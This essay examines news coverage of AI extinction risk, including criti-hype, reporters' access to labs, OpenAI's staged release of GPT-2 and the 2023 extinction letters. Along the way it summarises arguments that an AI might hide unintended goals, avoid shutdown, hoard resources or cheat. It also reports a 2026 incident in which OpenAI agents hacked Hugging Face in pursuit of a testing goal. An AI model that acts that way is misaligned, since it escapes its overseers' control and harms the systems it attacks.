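# AI Risk in the News: Doom, Hype and Reporters' Access to AI Labs

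## Extinction warnings, hype and access: what is in dispute

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically worsens humanity's prospects. Many of the people who warn of it work, or used to work, at AI labs, the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is awkward for journalists, because the people warning of disaster often have a stake in the product, and reporters often need the same company's cooperation to learn anything about it. Critics accuse the press of alternating between panic and scorn, and the labs of using the panic as advertising.

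In September 2026 the news site Zeteo ran two responses to a burst of warnings about AI. The best known warning came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Nate Soares wrote that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of this outcome. A day later, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the Canadian tech critic Paris Marx (2026) likened the scenario to the plot of a science fiction blockbuster and advised readers not to trust the industry's account of its own future.

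### The fear, and why insiders voice it

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to AI risk, that human ability is not a ceiling for machines. In Go, for example, programs went within a year from never beating the worst professionals in a match to never losing one to the best. They argue that an AI that far surpassed people at everything would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that such a system would be lethal.

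Richard Seymour, a critic of AI doomsaying, fairly summarises why an AI might pursue the wrong goals in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Training may instil a goal that nobody intended. A system with such a goal then has a reason to avoid being switched off and to hide the goal until it can act on it. The system need not hate people. Soares told the Brazilian magazine Exame in *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026) that people would lose to a far more capable AI if it merely competed with them for the same resources.

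Seymour thinks the argument relies on two meanings of "goal". On his account, a language model has no more inner purpose than a thermostat. When researchers speak of its goals, they are describing a regularity in its output, and a regularity cannot give rise to further goals such as self-preservation. This would be a serious gap if the argument needed inner purposes, but it is unclear that it does. Soares's claim in the Exame interview is about behaviour. He says that training on hundreds of millions of hard problems instils whatever habits help to solve them, including hoarding resources and cheating. A system with those habits could do damage whether or not it has inner purposes.

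The people building AI talk this way partly because their fear is older than their products. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, the writer Sebastian Mallaby recalled that DeepMind's two scientific founders met at a safety lecture, that Elon Musk and Sam Altman's early talks about OpenAI in 2015 were all about being safer than DeepMind, and that Anthropic began as a splinter group that thought OpenAI was not safe enough. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) can think of two reasons to build something you fear: someone else will build it otherwise, and if it doesn't kill you it might make you immortal. Seymour accepts that the insiders mean what they say, but he considers the first reason self-serving because it uses the danger to justify building.

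Smith reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, once put the risk of extinction at about 2%, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly put the risk of extinction or of things going "really, really badly" at 25% (and once at 10%). Alex Kantrowitz, in his newsletter Big Technology, calls such figures guesswork that looks mathematical because it is given as a percentage. He has a point about the precision, but someone who has thought hard about the question can still make a badly calibrated guess, so the imprecision is a poor guide to whether readers should worry.

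### Frame, hype and criti-hype

A frame is a writer's choice of which facts, causes and voices to emphasize. Soares and Marx had the same events before them. Soares framed them as a race, with worried employees as witnesses. Marx framed them as salesmanship, and the line under the headline names environmental damage by the companies as the greater threat. Part of Kantrowitz's piece roughly framed the same week as trouble for two stock market flotations. None of these frames requires a false statement, so fact-checking alone won't reveal a slant.

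Hype means exaggerated expectations of a technology. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* describes it as a wave of rising expectations, often followed by disappointment. The consultancy Gartner charted this pattern as a five-stage "Hype Cycle" in 1995. Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, reports the criticism that Gartner's curve is too simple, and treats hype as something people use deliberately to gain money and influence. The paper proposes the term "deep hype" for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can). Ordinary hype is short-lived because customers soon find out whether the product works. Deep hype involves claims so vague and so far in the future that hardly anyone can check them now, so attention and investment keep flowing. Forecasts of doom are just as hard to check, though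 that doesn't make them false.

Scholars disagree about whether frightening exaggeration counts as hype. Belsunces Gonçalves mostly uses the term for promises that play up benefits and play down limits, while Tech Policy Press' *Future Fatigue* includes both utopian and dystopian claims. The choice of definition affects how researchers classify the articles they count. A story about extinction is critical under the first definition, but may be among the most extreme examples of hype under the second.

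Criti-hype is the name for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product and merely reverses their sign. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*. His definition, as Seymour quotes it, is "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Maanas Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, took up the idea in a paper on AI products that cannot do what their sellers promise, and there the reasoning goes like this:

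1. A company, with help from the press, spreads an exaggerated account of what its product can do.
2. A critic takes the account as fact and describes the terrible things that would follow.
3. Lawmakers act on the imagined harm, and the harms that the real, faulty product causes go on.
4. The criticism itself vouches for the product, and more customers buy it.

Sharma's example is software whose makers claim it can read emotions from faces. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments would use it to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. A law based on that worry might ban the software at protests but still allow it in hiring and criminal investigations. Worse, the law would lead buyers to think the software works, though research has repeatedly contradicted the underlying theory that the same expression signals the same feeling in everyone. Sharma uses two borrowed phrases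 for the contrast, "wishful worries" and "actual agonies", and credits campaigners in Brussels with moving debate on the EU's AI Act from the first to the second.

Journalists also engage in criti-hype. A notice for a podcast with Vinsel, Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, says that Vice's own technology desk is "often fond of" it.

The meaning of "criti-hype" has since changed. Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, defines it as hyperbolic *self*-criticism that promotes the power of the technology. Seymour also uses the word this way. The critic in this version is the seller, rather than an outsider who helps the seller by mistake, as in Sharma's example. Both versions assume that the product falls short of the claim. Sharma had research on faces and feelings to show that. Nobody has a comparable result about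 superintelligence, so a writer who calls an extinction warning criti-hype is asserting that it is exaggerated and still needs to provide evidence.

### Three claims that travel together

People who complain about the coverage tend to hold some mixture of the following:

- Coverage divides into alarm (treating extinction as a serious prospect) and dismissal (treating the warning as fantasy or salesmanship).
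- The warnings are marketing.
- Access to the labs shapes coverage, and coverage shapes what the public believes.

Kantrowitz describes the division most bluntly, saying that only two opinions seem to get attention: that AI may well kill us all, and that saying so is marketing. Zeteo's pair of essays fits this description, though asking for one essay from each side will always produce two sides. Research on the press often uses another scale. *Ask Me Anything* (2026), a journal article on the hype around ChatGPT, describes perceptions of AI as moving between hopes and fears, "redemption or doom". Marx fits neither end of that scale, since a writer can dismiss extinction and still expect nothing good from AI. Most stories may also sit at neither end. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Rasmus Nielsen surveyed the studies as director of the Reuters Institute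 at Oxford and found the coverage mostly industry-led and favourable, despite technologists' complaints about "killer robots".

### What "it's just marketing" means

The claim that extinction warnings are marketing relies on the idea that any product able to end the world must be powerful. It combines the claims that insiders warn in order to sell, that warning helps them sell, and that the danger is exaggerated. A hypothetical case shows that one of these can be true when another is false.

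Whether a warning is meant to sell a product, whether it does, and whether it is accurate are separate questions. Suppose a firm prints a warning on its drums of weedkiller that drifting spray can kill trees in the next field. Perhaps the sales manager wrote it to make the product sound strong, but farmers buy something milder, and the spray does kill trees. Or perhaps the firm's chemist wrote it out of worry for the orchards, but farmers take it as a sign of strength and orders double. The spray again kills trees, so the warning is accurate and increases sales, though nobody meant it to. Or the chemist is just as sincere but has misread her measurements, so the warning exaggerates the danger. Farmers stay away, and the spray kills no trees.

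Writers on AI disagree about whether warnings of its dangers help sell it, and whether they are meant to, though they often use the same words. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, writes that the risks can be real and that the warnings are part of the sell, "intentional or not". Seymour believes that the insiders are sincere, but also that their warnings are exaggerated and help sell AI. According to the full headline of Marx's essay, which gives profit as the industry's motive, the sales effect is intentional. Smith and Kantrowitz deny that the warnings help sales. Smith imagines a door-to-door salesman whose microwave paralyses your family and has a 2 to 25% chance of destroying the human race. Kantrowitz points out that politicians used the latest warnings to call for hearings and pauses, just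 when OpenAI and Anthropic need fast growth to justify their valuations. He adds that speaking out is good marketing for the whistleblower, who can expect podcasts, book deals and jobs at lobby groups.

Much of the disagreement over the effect of extinction warnings comes from considering different audiences. Smith is thinking of households, while Serazio is thinking largely of investors, who have put vast sums into the labs and could hardly justify that spending better than by backing the most powerful technology in history. A warning could repel households and attract investors at the same time. Serazio's own research hints at this. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, which suggests that companies don't lead with doom when they advertise to the public. The study covers only consumer advertising,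 so it doesn't measure how investors react to warnings.

Intentions are even harder to establish, because they vary from person to person and leave few traces. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records an early version of the accusation, that Elon Musk raised the alarm to increase sales or get ahead in the race. It also records a reply, that Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made the accusation. The donation is decent evidence that his worry was genuine, but it doesn't rule out that he later found the worry useful.

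Jones questions whether the extinction warnings are true by listing failed predictions from the technology industry, including Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years. The list is a good reason to distrust executives' forecasts, but it is a poor guide to the danger of extinction. Most of its entries are promises about products that came to little, and several of the extinction forecasts run for a decade or more. Kantrowitz cites evidence for the warnings from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in pursuit of a testing goal. The hack confirms that such systems can coordinate an attack that nobody ordered. Causing extinction would take far more, and Kantrowitz himself calls the larger fear speculation for now.

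### Access and embargoes

Access means the interviews, visits, early briefings or early use of a product that a company grants to chosen reporters. It often comes with an embargo, an agreement not to publish the information before a set time. A lab might send its announcement to a dozen reporters on a Friday for release on Tuesday morning. The reporters then have the weekend to read and make calls, and the lab gets a dozen stories at once. A reporter outside the arrangement starts on Tuesday with the lab's press release and the other reporters' articles.

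Access to a lab can bias a story by making the reporter cautious. A journalist who wants another interview next month may drop the hardest question or bury the damaging paragraph. Even a reporter who isn't cautious can spend three days in a lab, describe everything accurately, and still have seen only the demonstrations that staff chose to run. An editor can look for softening by comparing the article with the reporter's notes, but the notes won't reveal what the staff left out. Only outside tests, leaked documents or later events can reveal that.

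Two other things could explain the same friendly article. The company may invite reporters who already think well of it. Plenty of credulous coverage also needs no access, because reporters can just copy a press release. Jones complains that interviewers repeated round percentages and sat amazed in front of Coxon without asking for evidence. Coxon had already left Anthropic by then, so fear of losing the company's favour explains little of their behaviour.

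The last link, from coverage to belief, is hard to test because influence may run both ways. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) describes technology, media, public perception and regulation as influencing each other in a cycle. Frightening articles may alarm readers, or editors may be responding to fears their readers already have. Survey experiments avoid this problem by showing randomly assigned groups different texts and comparing their answers. To test claims about what newspapers print, researchers mainly use content analysis, coding a defined sample of articles by fixed rules and counting the results.

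| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage divides into alarm and dismissal | Content analyses place most stories about extinction at one pole or the other | Most such stories weigh the claim, or report it as plain business news |
| Intention: insiders warn in order to sell | Internal messages plan a warning as promotion | Insiders gave the same warning in private, before they had a product, or at a cost to themselves |
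| Effect: warnings help labs sell | Sales or investment rise after a warning, beyond what a new product explains | Customers leave, investors hesitate, governments impose limits |
| Truth: the danger is exaggerated | Independent testers cannot reproduce the abilities a lab describes | Independent tests or real incidents confirm them |
| Access shapes coverage | The same reporters write more gently with access than without it, or miss what documents later reveal | Reporters with access publish damaging findings as often as those without |
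| Coverage shapes belief | Groups in a survey experiment answer differently after reading different stories | Answers barely move, or drift back within days |

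## GPT-2 in 2019: a model withheld as too dangerous

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write passable prose, and said it would not publish the full version because of the danger. The danger it had in mind was far less serious than human extinction. GPT-2 was an ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT, and sceptics have cited the episode ever since as a case of a lab raising a false alarm.

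### What OpenAI released and what it kept back

GPT-2 learned by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the researchers gathered the text from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links that other users had given at least three points. This training also taught the model to answer questions about a passage, summarise and translate a little, though specialised systems did all of these better. Most impressively, GPT-2 could continue a given opening in the same style for a page or more.

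GPT-2 was far from reliable. OpenAI said that getting a good sample usually took a few tries, and that the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on subjects common online, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI published a version with 117 million, along with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset.

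The company listed four malicious uses it could imagine: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up information such as passwords). The post doesn't mention extinction or an AI escaping its makers' control.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that some other researchers could build the same thing, but it thought withholding the model would limit who did so first and give the field time to discuss when to publish.

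### The briefing and the headlines

Some reporters tried GPT-2 before most researchers could judge it. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, recalls that OpenAI gave selected news outlets limited access to a demo. Nolan doesn't name them, but two appear to be Wired and MIT Technology Review. Wired had tested the model itself, according to Robitzski (2019), in *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous*. On the day of the announcement, MIT Technology Review ran a full story by Knight (2019), *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news*, which opens with an invented bulletin about Russia declaring war on the United States.

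The terms of reporters' access are harder to establish. An embargo would explain the same-day stories, but Nolan mentions only that access was limited. Even without an embargo, that limited what reporters could find out. A reporter with a demo can type in an opening and read what the model writes next. Working out whether the model would make disinformation cheaper takes much longer, and outside specialists didn't have the full model to test.

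OpenAI said it was withholding the model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". Knight's headline stayed close to that, naming fake news as the risk. A blog that reposted the story the next day listed it as "The brilliant language AI too dangerous to release". Robitzski's headline for the site Futurism was "Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous to release". In November, The Verge's headline was "OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous to share", and the news forum Slashdot copied it.

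OpenAI's announcement does not contain the words "too dangerous". They are a defensible paraphrase, because a lab that withholds a model over misuse does think, at least for the moment, that releasing it is too dangerous. But the phrase leaves out the kind of danger and OpenAI's doubt. Someone who saw only the headline could imagine anything from spam to killer robots. In an essay that year, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell called one such headline "overwrought", though Mitchell was impressed by the model and thought its text "astoundingly humanlike".

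### What researchers objected to

On the day of the announcement, Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, called it "a win-win-win for OpenAI" in a tweet collected by the technology news site Packt Hub. He thought that the work was good, that withholding the model inflated its reputation while stopping anyone from replicating it, and that OpenAI got to talk about saving the world by ramping up fear of AI. A day later Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning professor at Caltech, told OpenAI that it was doing the "opposite of open". She said other groups were working on similar models and OpenAI was hyping its own as if nobody had done anything like it before.

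The complaint about replication was serious. Much of the case for worry rested on samples of GPT-2's writing that OpenAI's staff admitted, in a footnote, to picking by hand. They believed the samples were "not too unrepresentative", but outsiders couldn't check because the small public version wrote less coherently than the full one. OpenAI had shown drafts of its post to several outside academics, including Sam Bowman, a language-processing specialist then at New York University, but reading a draft doesn't allow the checks that running the model does.

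Riedl's tweet lists what OpenAI gained, but it contains no evidence for the charge that OpenAI withheld the model for publicity.

OpenAI defended its decision partly by arguing that the field needed practice. Jack Clark, its policy director at the time, told MIT Technology Review that if researchers ever succeed in building AGI, they will need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that they have to create those examples if none exist. On this view, withholding GPT-2 could be useful practice even if the model was not very dangerous. In its announcement, OpenAI also cited biotechnology and computer security, where researchers had long debated whether to publish findings that others could misuse.

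Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute had staged the release of Grover, a similar model. His objection is the hardest to answer, since a lab can release a model in stages without previewing it to the press. Clark could have replied that a precedent does little good if nobody hears about it. That would justify telling other researchers, but it is a weaker reason to give reporters a demo.

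### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI named its plan "staged release". It would publish increasingly large versions and look for misuse after each one.

| Month (2019) | Largest public version | What OpenAI did with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million parameters | Withheld it |
| May | 345 million | Shared the two larger versions with partners in AI and security |
| August | 774 million | Still withheld the full model from the public |
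| November | 1.5 billion | Published everything left, with code |

(OpenAI later restated the sizes of the smaller versions, so some accounts give 124 and 355 million for the first two.)

For a while, other developers followed OpenAI's example. OpenAI noted in its August update that Hugging Face had chosen not to release the large version of a chatbot based on GPT-2, and that Grover's makers had also kept their biggest models back. But Clark came to suspect that withholding GPT-2 had led more people to replicate it, because some of them wanted to "prove us wrong". By November other groups had released larger models than GPT-2. OpenAI said it had finished its release schedule anyway, to give the field a complete test case.

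The AI news site Synced (2019) reported the final release on 5 November. OpenAI published mixed findings on misuse at the same time.

Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version that was already public and 6.07 for the next smaller version. OpenAI treated the small difference between the top two scores as a reason to release the full model. That difference also means that withholding the full model after August probably gave little protection.

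Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model. They further trained versions of GPT-2 on material from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and generated synthetic propaganda for each.

OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but most of the articles it flagged could still be human-written. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one article in a hundred came from a machine, then out of 10,000 articles it would catch 95 written by machines and wrongly flag 495 written by people. OpenAI judged the detector too weak to use alone.

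OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, and it admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. The finding covers only the smaller versions and whatever OpenAI's partners did with the larger ones, because the public did not have the full model during those nine months. The period after November provides better evidence about the full model, and it supports the sceptics, because no wave of abuse followed.

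### Judgements in hindsight

Clark, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, revisited the 2019 list of misuses in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2024). He found that everything on the list had happened, mostly with much better systems released far later, and that the harm was smaller than he had expected. The list had missed the most disruptive use, which was people churning out low-grade text to make money online.

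He thought the team got the timing wrong because they had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the model, when few groups have a lab's skill and money. Misuse spread once products like ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. He also regretted how little evidence the team had offered. They had compared machine-written news articles with real ones, but had no experiment to support their claim about impersonation. Delaying release could only have worked briefly, since by his rough, deliberately cautious estimates, training GPT-2 cost $100,000 in 2019 and $500 five years later.

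OpenAI's official account has shifted too. In a 2025 post on safety, the company said it had been cautious with GPT-2 because it then expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, and the only way to prepare for that was to treat weak systems with outsized care. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement and later left the company, called this rewriting history. Nolan reports him as saying that "none of it" rested on such a leap. Brundage said OpenAI had released the model step by step, sharing lessons as it went, and many security experts had thanked it. He feared that the new account would make caution look alarmist unless someone could prove an imminent danger.

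Brundage was defending his own work, but the 2019 documents mostly support him. Clark's remark about historical examples shows that OpenAI was rehearsing for AGI, but the announcement's argument doesn't depend on AGI arriving suddenly, and the misuses it lists are ones OpenAI feared from GPT-2 and similar models.

Sam Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that OpenAI had been nervous about GPT-2 because it wasn't sure of the effects on society, and that "obviously in retrospect that was a misplaced worry". He says the worry led OpenAI to "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems step by step and learning from how people use them. He has an interest in that lesson, since iterative deployment is also the policy under which OpenAI releases products.

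As a forecast, the warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm, and the people who made it mostly accept that. Whether withholding the model was reasonable depends on what OpenAI knew in February 2019. GPT-2 wrote convincingly about half the time on familiar subjects, and OpenAI had little idea what strangers would do with it. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, while a nine-month delay slowed researchers somewhat and irritated them a lot. A precaution isn't a mistake just because the harm it guarded against never happened. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, makes a related point about the 2025 post: it would be a bad sign for later decisions if OpenAI remembered only that it "looked silly" and never worked out exactly why the choice was wrong.

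The presentation is harder to defend. Clark's own complaint about thin evidence applies to the press demo as much as to the post, because reporters could not supply the missing evidence. Clark and Brundage have both treated the worry as genuine, years later and after leaving the company, and Clark did so while conceding that he had been wrong, which is decent evidence of sincerity. It is unclear whether OpenAI benefited. It got plenty of headlines and ended its announcement with a line about hiring, but it also annoyed many of the researchers it might have hired and eventually gave the model away.

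### The sceptics' precedent

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding flaws in software, and GPT-2 was soon back in the news. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, recalled that OpenAI had eventually released the supposedly dangerous model and "nothing happened", except that people grew more curious about what OpenAI was building. Thomas Germain of the BBC, in *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had been an executive at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2. Three of the seven people who signed the 2019 announcement (Amodei, his sister Daniela and Clark) later co-founded Anthropic.

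That same month, users of the forum Hacker News (2026) shared a 2019 Slate story about GPT-2. One reader admitted to "a minor conniption until I saw the year". Another thought OpenAI had been right by accident, because there is now so much low-quality content.

The comparison is fair evidence that people at a lab can overrate the danger of their newest model. Some of the same people are still making such judgements, and outsiders have good reason to want more than a lab's word. But the comparison is poor evidence about how dangerous any later model is, since GPT-2 was harmless largely because it was weak. A spammer would have had to throw away about half of what it wrote, even on familiar subjects. OpenAI said in November 2019 that misuse would become more likely as the text grew more reliable and coherent, and by Clark's account this happened with later models.

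GPT-2 is also a poor precedent for arguments about extinction, because OpenAI's warning was about fake news, impersonation and spam. Germain's essay moves from GPT-2 to executives' talk of the end of the world within a few paragraphs, a jump that the old "too dangerous" headlines make easy. The warning did not come true on time, which is a reason to ask for better evidence when a lab says a model can do harm, but that has almost no bearing on whether a far more capable system could kill everyone.

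## The extinction letters of 2023

In 2023, four years after GPT-2, two open letters, an essay and a resignation put warnings about the end of humanity on the front pages within about nine weeks. ChatGPT was a few months old, and Microsoft and Google were racing to add chatbots to their search engines.

### From a pause to extinction

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023 and released the following week, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs would not stop, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check.

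The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The letter's early signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, the head of the Quebec research institute Mila, which announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer* (2023). The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The closest passage is a question about whether to build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

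Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for Time, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under current conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He argued that engineers normally learn from their failures, but a failure with such a system would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He thought the safety problem could easily take 30 years to solve, so he wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He also called for a falling cap on the computing power anyone may use for training, and a record of all sales of GPUs, the chips that labs use to train AI. He wanted governments to be willing to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

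On 1 May The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton's research on neural networks, which learn skills by analysing data, laid the groundwork for today's chatbots. Metz (2023) wrote in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* that Hinton had long thought such systems handled language worse than people do, but had changed his mind the year before. He now suspected that what goes on inside them might be "actually a lot better than what is going on in the brain".

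The last and shortest text came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories declared that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside" other threats to whole societies, including pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

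No head of a major AI lab had signed the March letter, which would have halted work on their next models. Three lab heads signed the May statement, which described a far worse danger but committed them to nothing, so their signatures are weak evidence of how much they would give up to avoid that danger.

### What the headlines changed

Most of the headlines were defensible, but small changes of wording altered who was warning, and about what.

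Fortune (2023) put "6 month ban creating powerful ai" in the web address of its story on the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute had to explain in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already on sale. The word "ban" was not absurd, since the letter asked for a government moratorium, but the limit to systems more powerful than GPT-4 was important because it left everything the public was then using untouched.

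Metz wrote of Hinton that "a part of him" now regretted his life's work, but Fortune (2023) left out "a part of him" and reported that he regretted it. Both stories quoted the excuse he consoled himself with, that somebody else would have done the work otherwise. The Daily Times, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that Hinton corrected the account of his departure in a tweet the same day, saying that he had left to speak freely and had no wish to criticise Google. The newsletter article *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* noted that he also thought Google had acted responsibly.

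Retellings of the May statement exaggerated it, starting with its own sponsor's. The statement called the risk of extinction from AI a priority "alongside" nuclear war, without saying that the two were equally likely or urgent. But the headline on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". TheWrap's *AI Leaders Warn* went a little further and told readers that the signatories wanted AI taken "just as seriously as" a pandemic or nuclear war. Reporters who borrowed the comparison could fairly say that the campaigners had made it first.

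Editors also shifted the emphasis from scientists to executives. The press release credited the warning to "Top AI Scientists" and named Hinton and Bengio before any executive. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) led with executives, and The New York Times chose "Industry Leaders" for its headline. That was a sound news judgement, since it is more unusual for a company chief to sign such a warning than for a professor, but it also made the claim that the warning was marketing much easier to believe. The web address of the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) contains the question "is it a marketing ploy", though the headline does not.

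Some coverage was dismissive. Gizmodo called the statement "a bunch of millionaires wringing their hands", a poor description of a list that included more than a hundred professors of AI. The Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) opened more gently, with the remark that sounding alarms about AI had become "a popular pastime", but went on to take Hinton's alarm seriously.

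Summaries of Yudkowsky's essay left out the most. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, wrote in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* that within days the debate had gone from a six-month pause to "data centers should be bombed". Yudkowsky had proposed an international agreement, enforced by air power as a last resort, and that summary leaves out the agreement. But it accurately conveys how far he was prepared to go. He wanted the threat to apply to countries that had never joined, and wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop large training runs.

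### Fear as a sales pitch

The argument that company chiefs gain from such warnings appeared two months before any of them signed the statement. In the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), technology columnist Brian Merchant asked why an executive would keep telling the public how worried he was about his own product. He was referring to Sam Altman, who had said he was "a little bit scared", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had said the models would one day make it easy to do great harm.

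Merchant thought fear helped OpenAI by making the public curious enough to try its product. More importantly, he thought it persuaded companies to buy, and they were likely to bring in most of the money. He cited the historian David Noble, who found that managers automated factories in the 1970s and 1980s largely because they feared falling behind competitors. By the same reasoning, a firm that expects an upheaval will pay for the software whether or not it is much use.

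This plausibly explains why companies buy software, but the fear it describes is fear of rivals. Merchant's best example is a paper by OpenAI and University of Pennsylvania researchers, which estimated that language models could affect at least half the tasks in about 19% of jobs. A manager who reads that may well call OpenAI. A warning that AI might kill everyone seems to add little to the pitch beyond a general impression of power, and Merchant offers no sales figures to show that it adds anything.

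Merchant also wrote that if you really believe your product is dangerous, you don't attach it to a search engine that billions of people can use. Altman's answer was that OpenAI should deploy iteratively, so that it made its mistakes while the stakes were low. People who sincerely fear AI can also behave this way because they think someone else will build it otherwise. Noah Smith gave this reason, and Yudkowsky described researchers who act on it. Merchant's argument is a good reason to think badly of that conduct, but it can't show that the fear is fake.

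Weiss-Blatt extended Merchant's argument to people with no software to sell. Altman at least used doom to promote actual products, she wrote, whereas for Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, a campaigner against social media who had turned to AI, the panic itself was the product and the source of income. In Techdirt's *2023*, a review of the year, she described a "well-oiled" machine and wrote that effective altruists, who try to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI. One of their foundations, Open Philanthropy, had supplied over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's money, and Musk had supplied nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's.

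Her figure for Musk is misleading because it rests on the accounts for a single year, 2021, when his foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million. Weiss-Blatt reports in a later Freethink essay, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, that the institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency that same year, over a hundred times as much. Musk was an important early donor, but by 2023 the institute hardly needed his money.

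Weiss-Blatt makes a stronger point when she complains that reporters seldom told readers who funded the groups issuing the warnings. Readers deserve to know about a group's donors and philosophy, just as they deserve to know when a drinks company has funded a study of sugar. She also has evidence for why editors liked the warnings. A Guardian writer reported that his piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its companion on the best cases.

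But knowing who paid for a warning doesn't settle whether it is right, and Weiss-Blatt often writes as if it did. Her checklist for spotting an "AI doomer" includes making up fake scenarios and having no evidence for them, so anyone who fits it is wrong by definition. In an April 2026 post listed on *nirit.weiss-blatt's Techdirt Profile*, she objects to a documentary for placing the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li next to "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". She means Yudkowsky, who wrote one but has also worked on the safety of advanced AI since 2001.

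### Who signed, and what it cost them

Defenders of the letters can point first to who signed them. The May signatories included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Andrew Barto, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning; and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Most of these people were not selling a chatbot. A large number of academics, some in China, signed without being paid, which makes the statement harder to dismiss as an advertisement for OpenAI.

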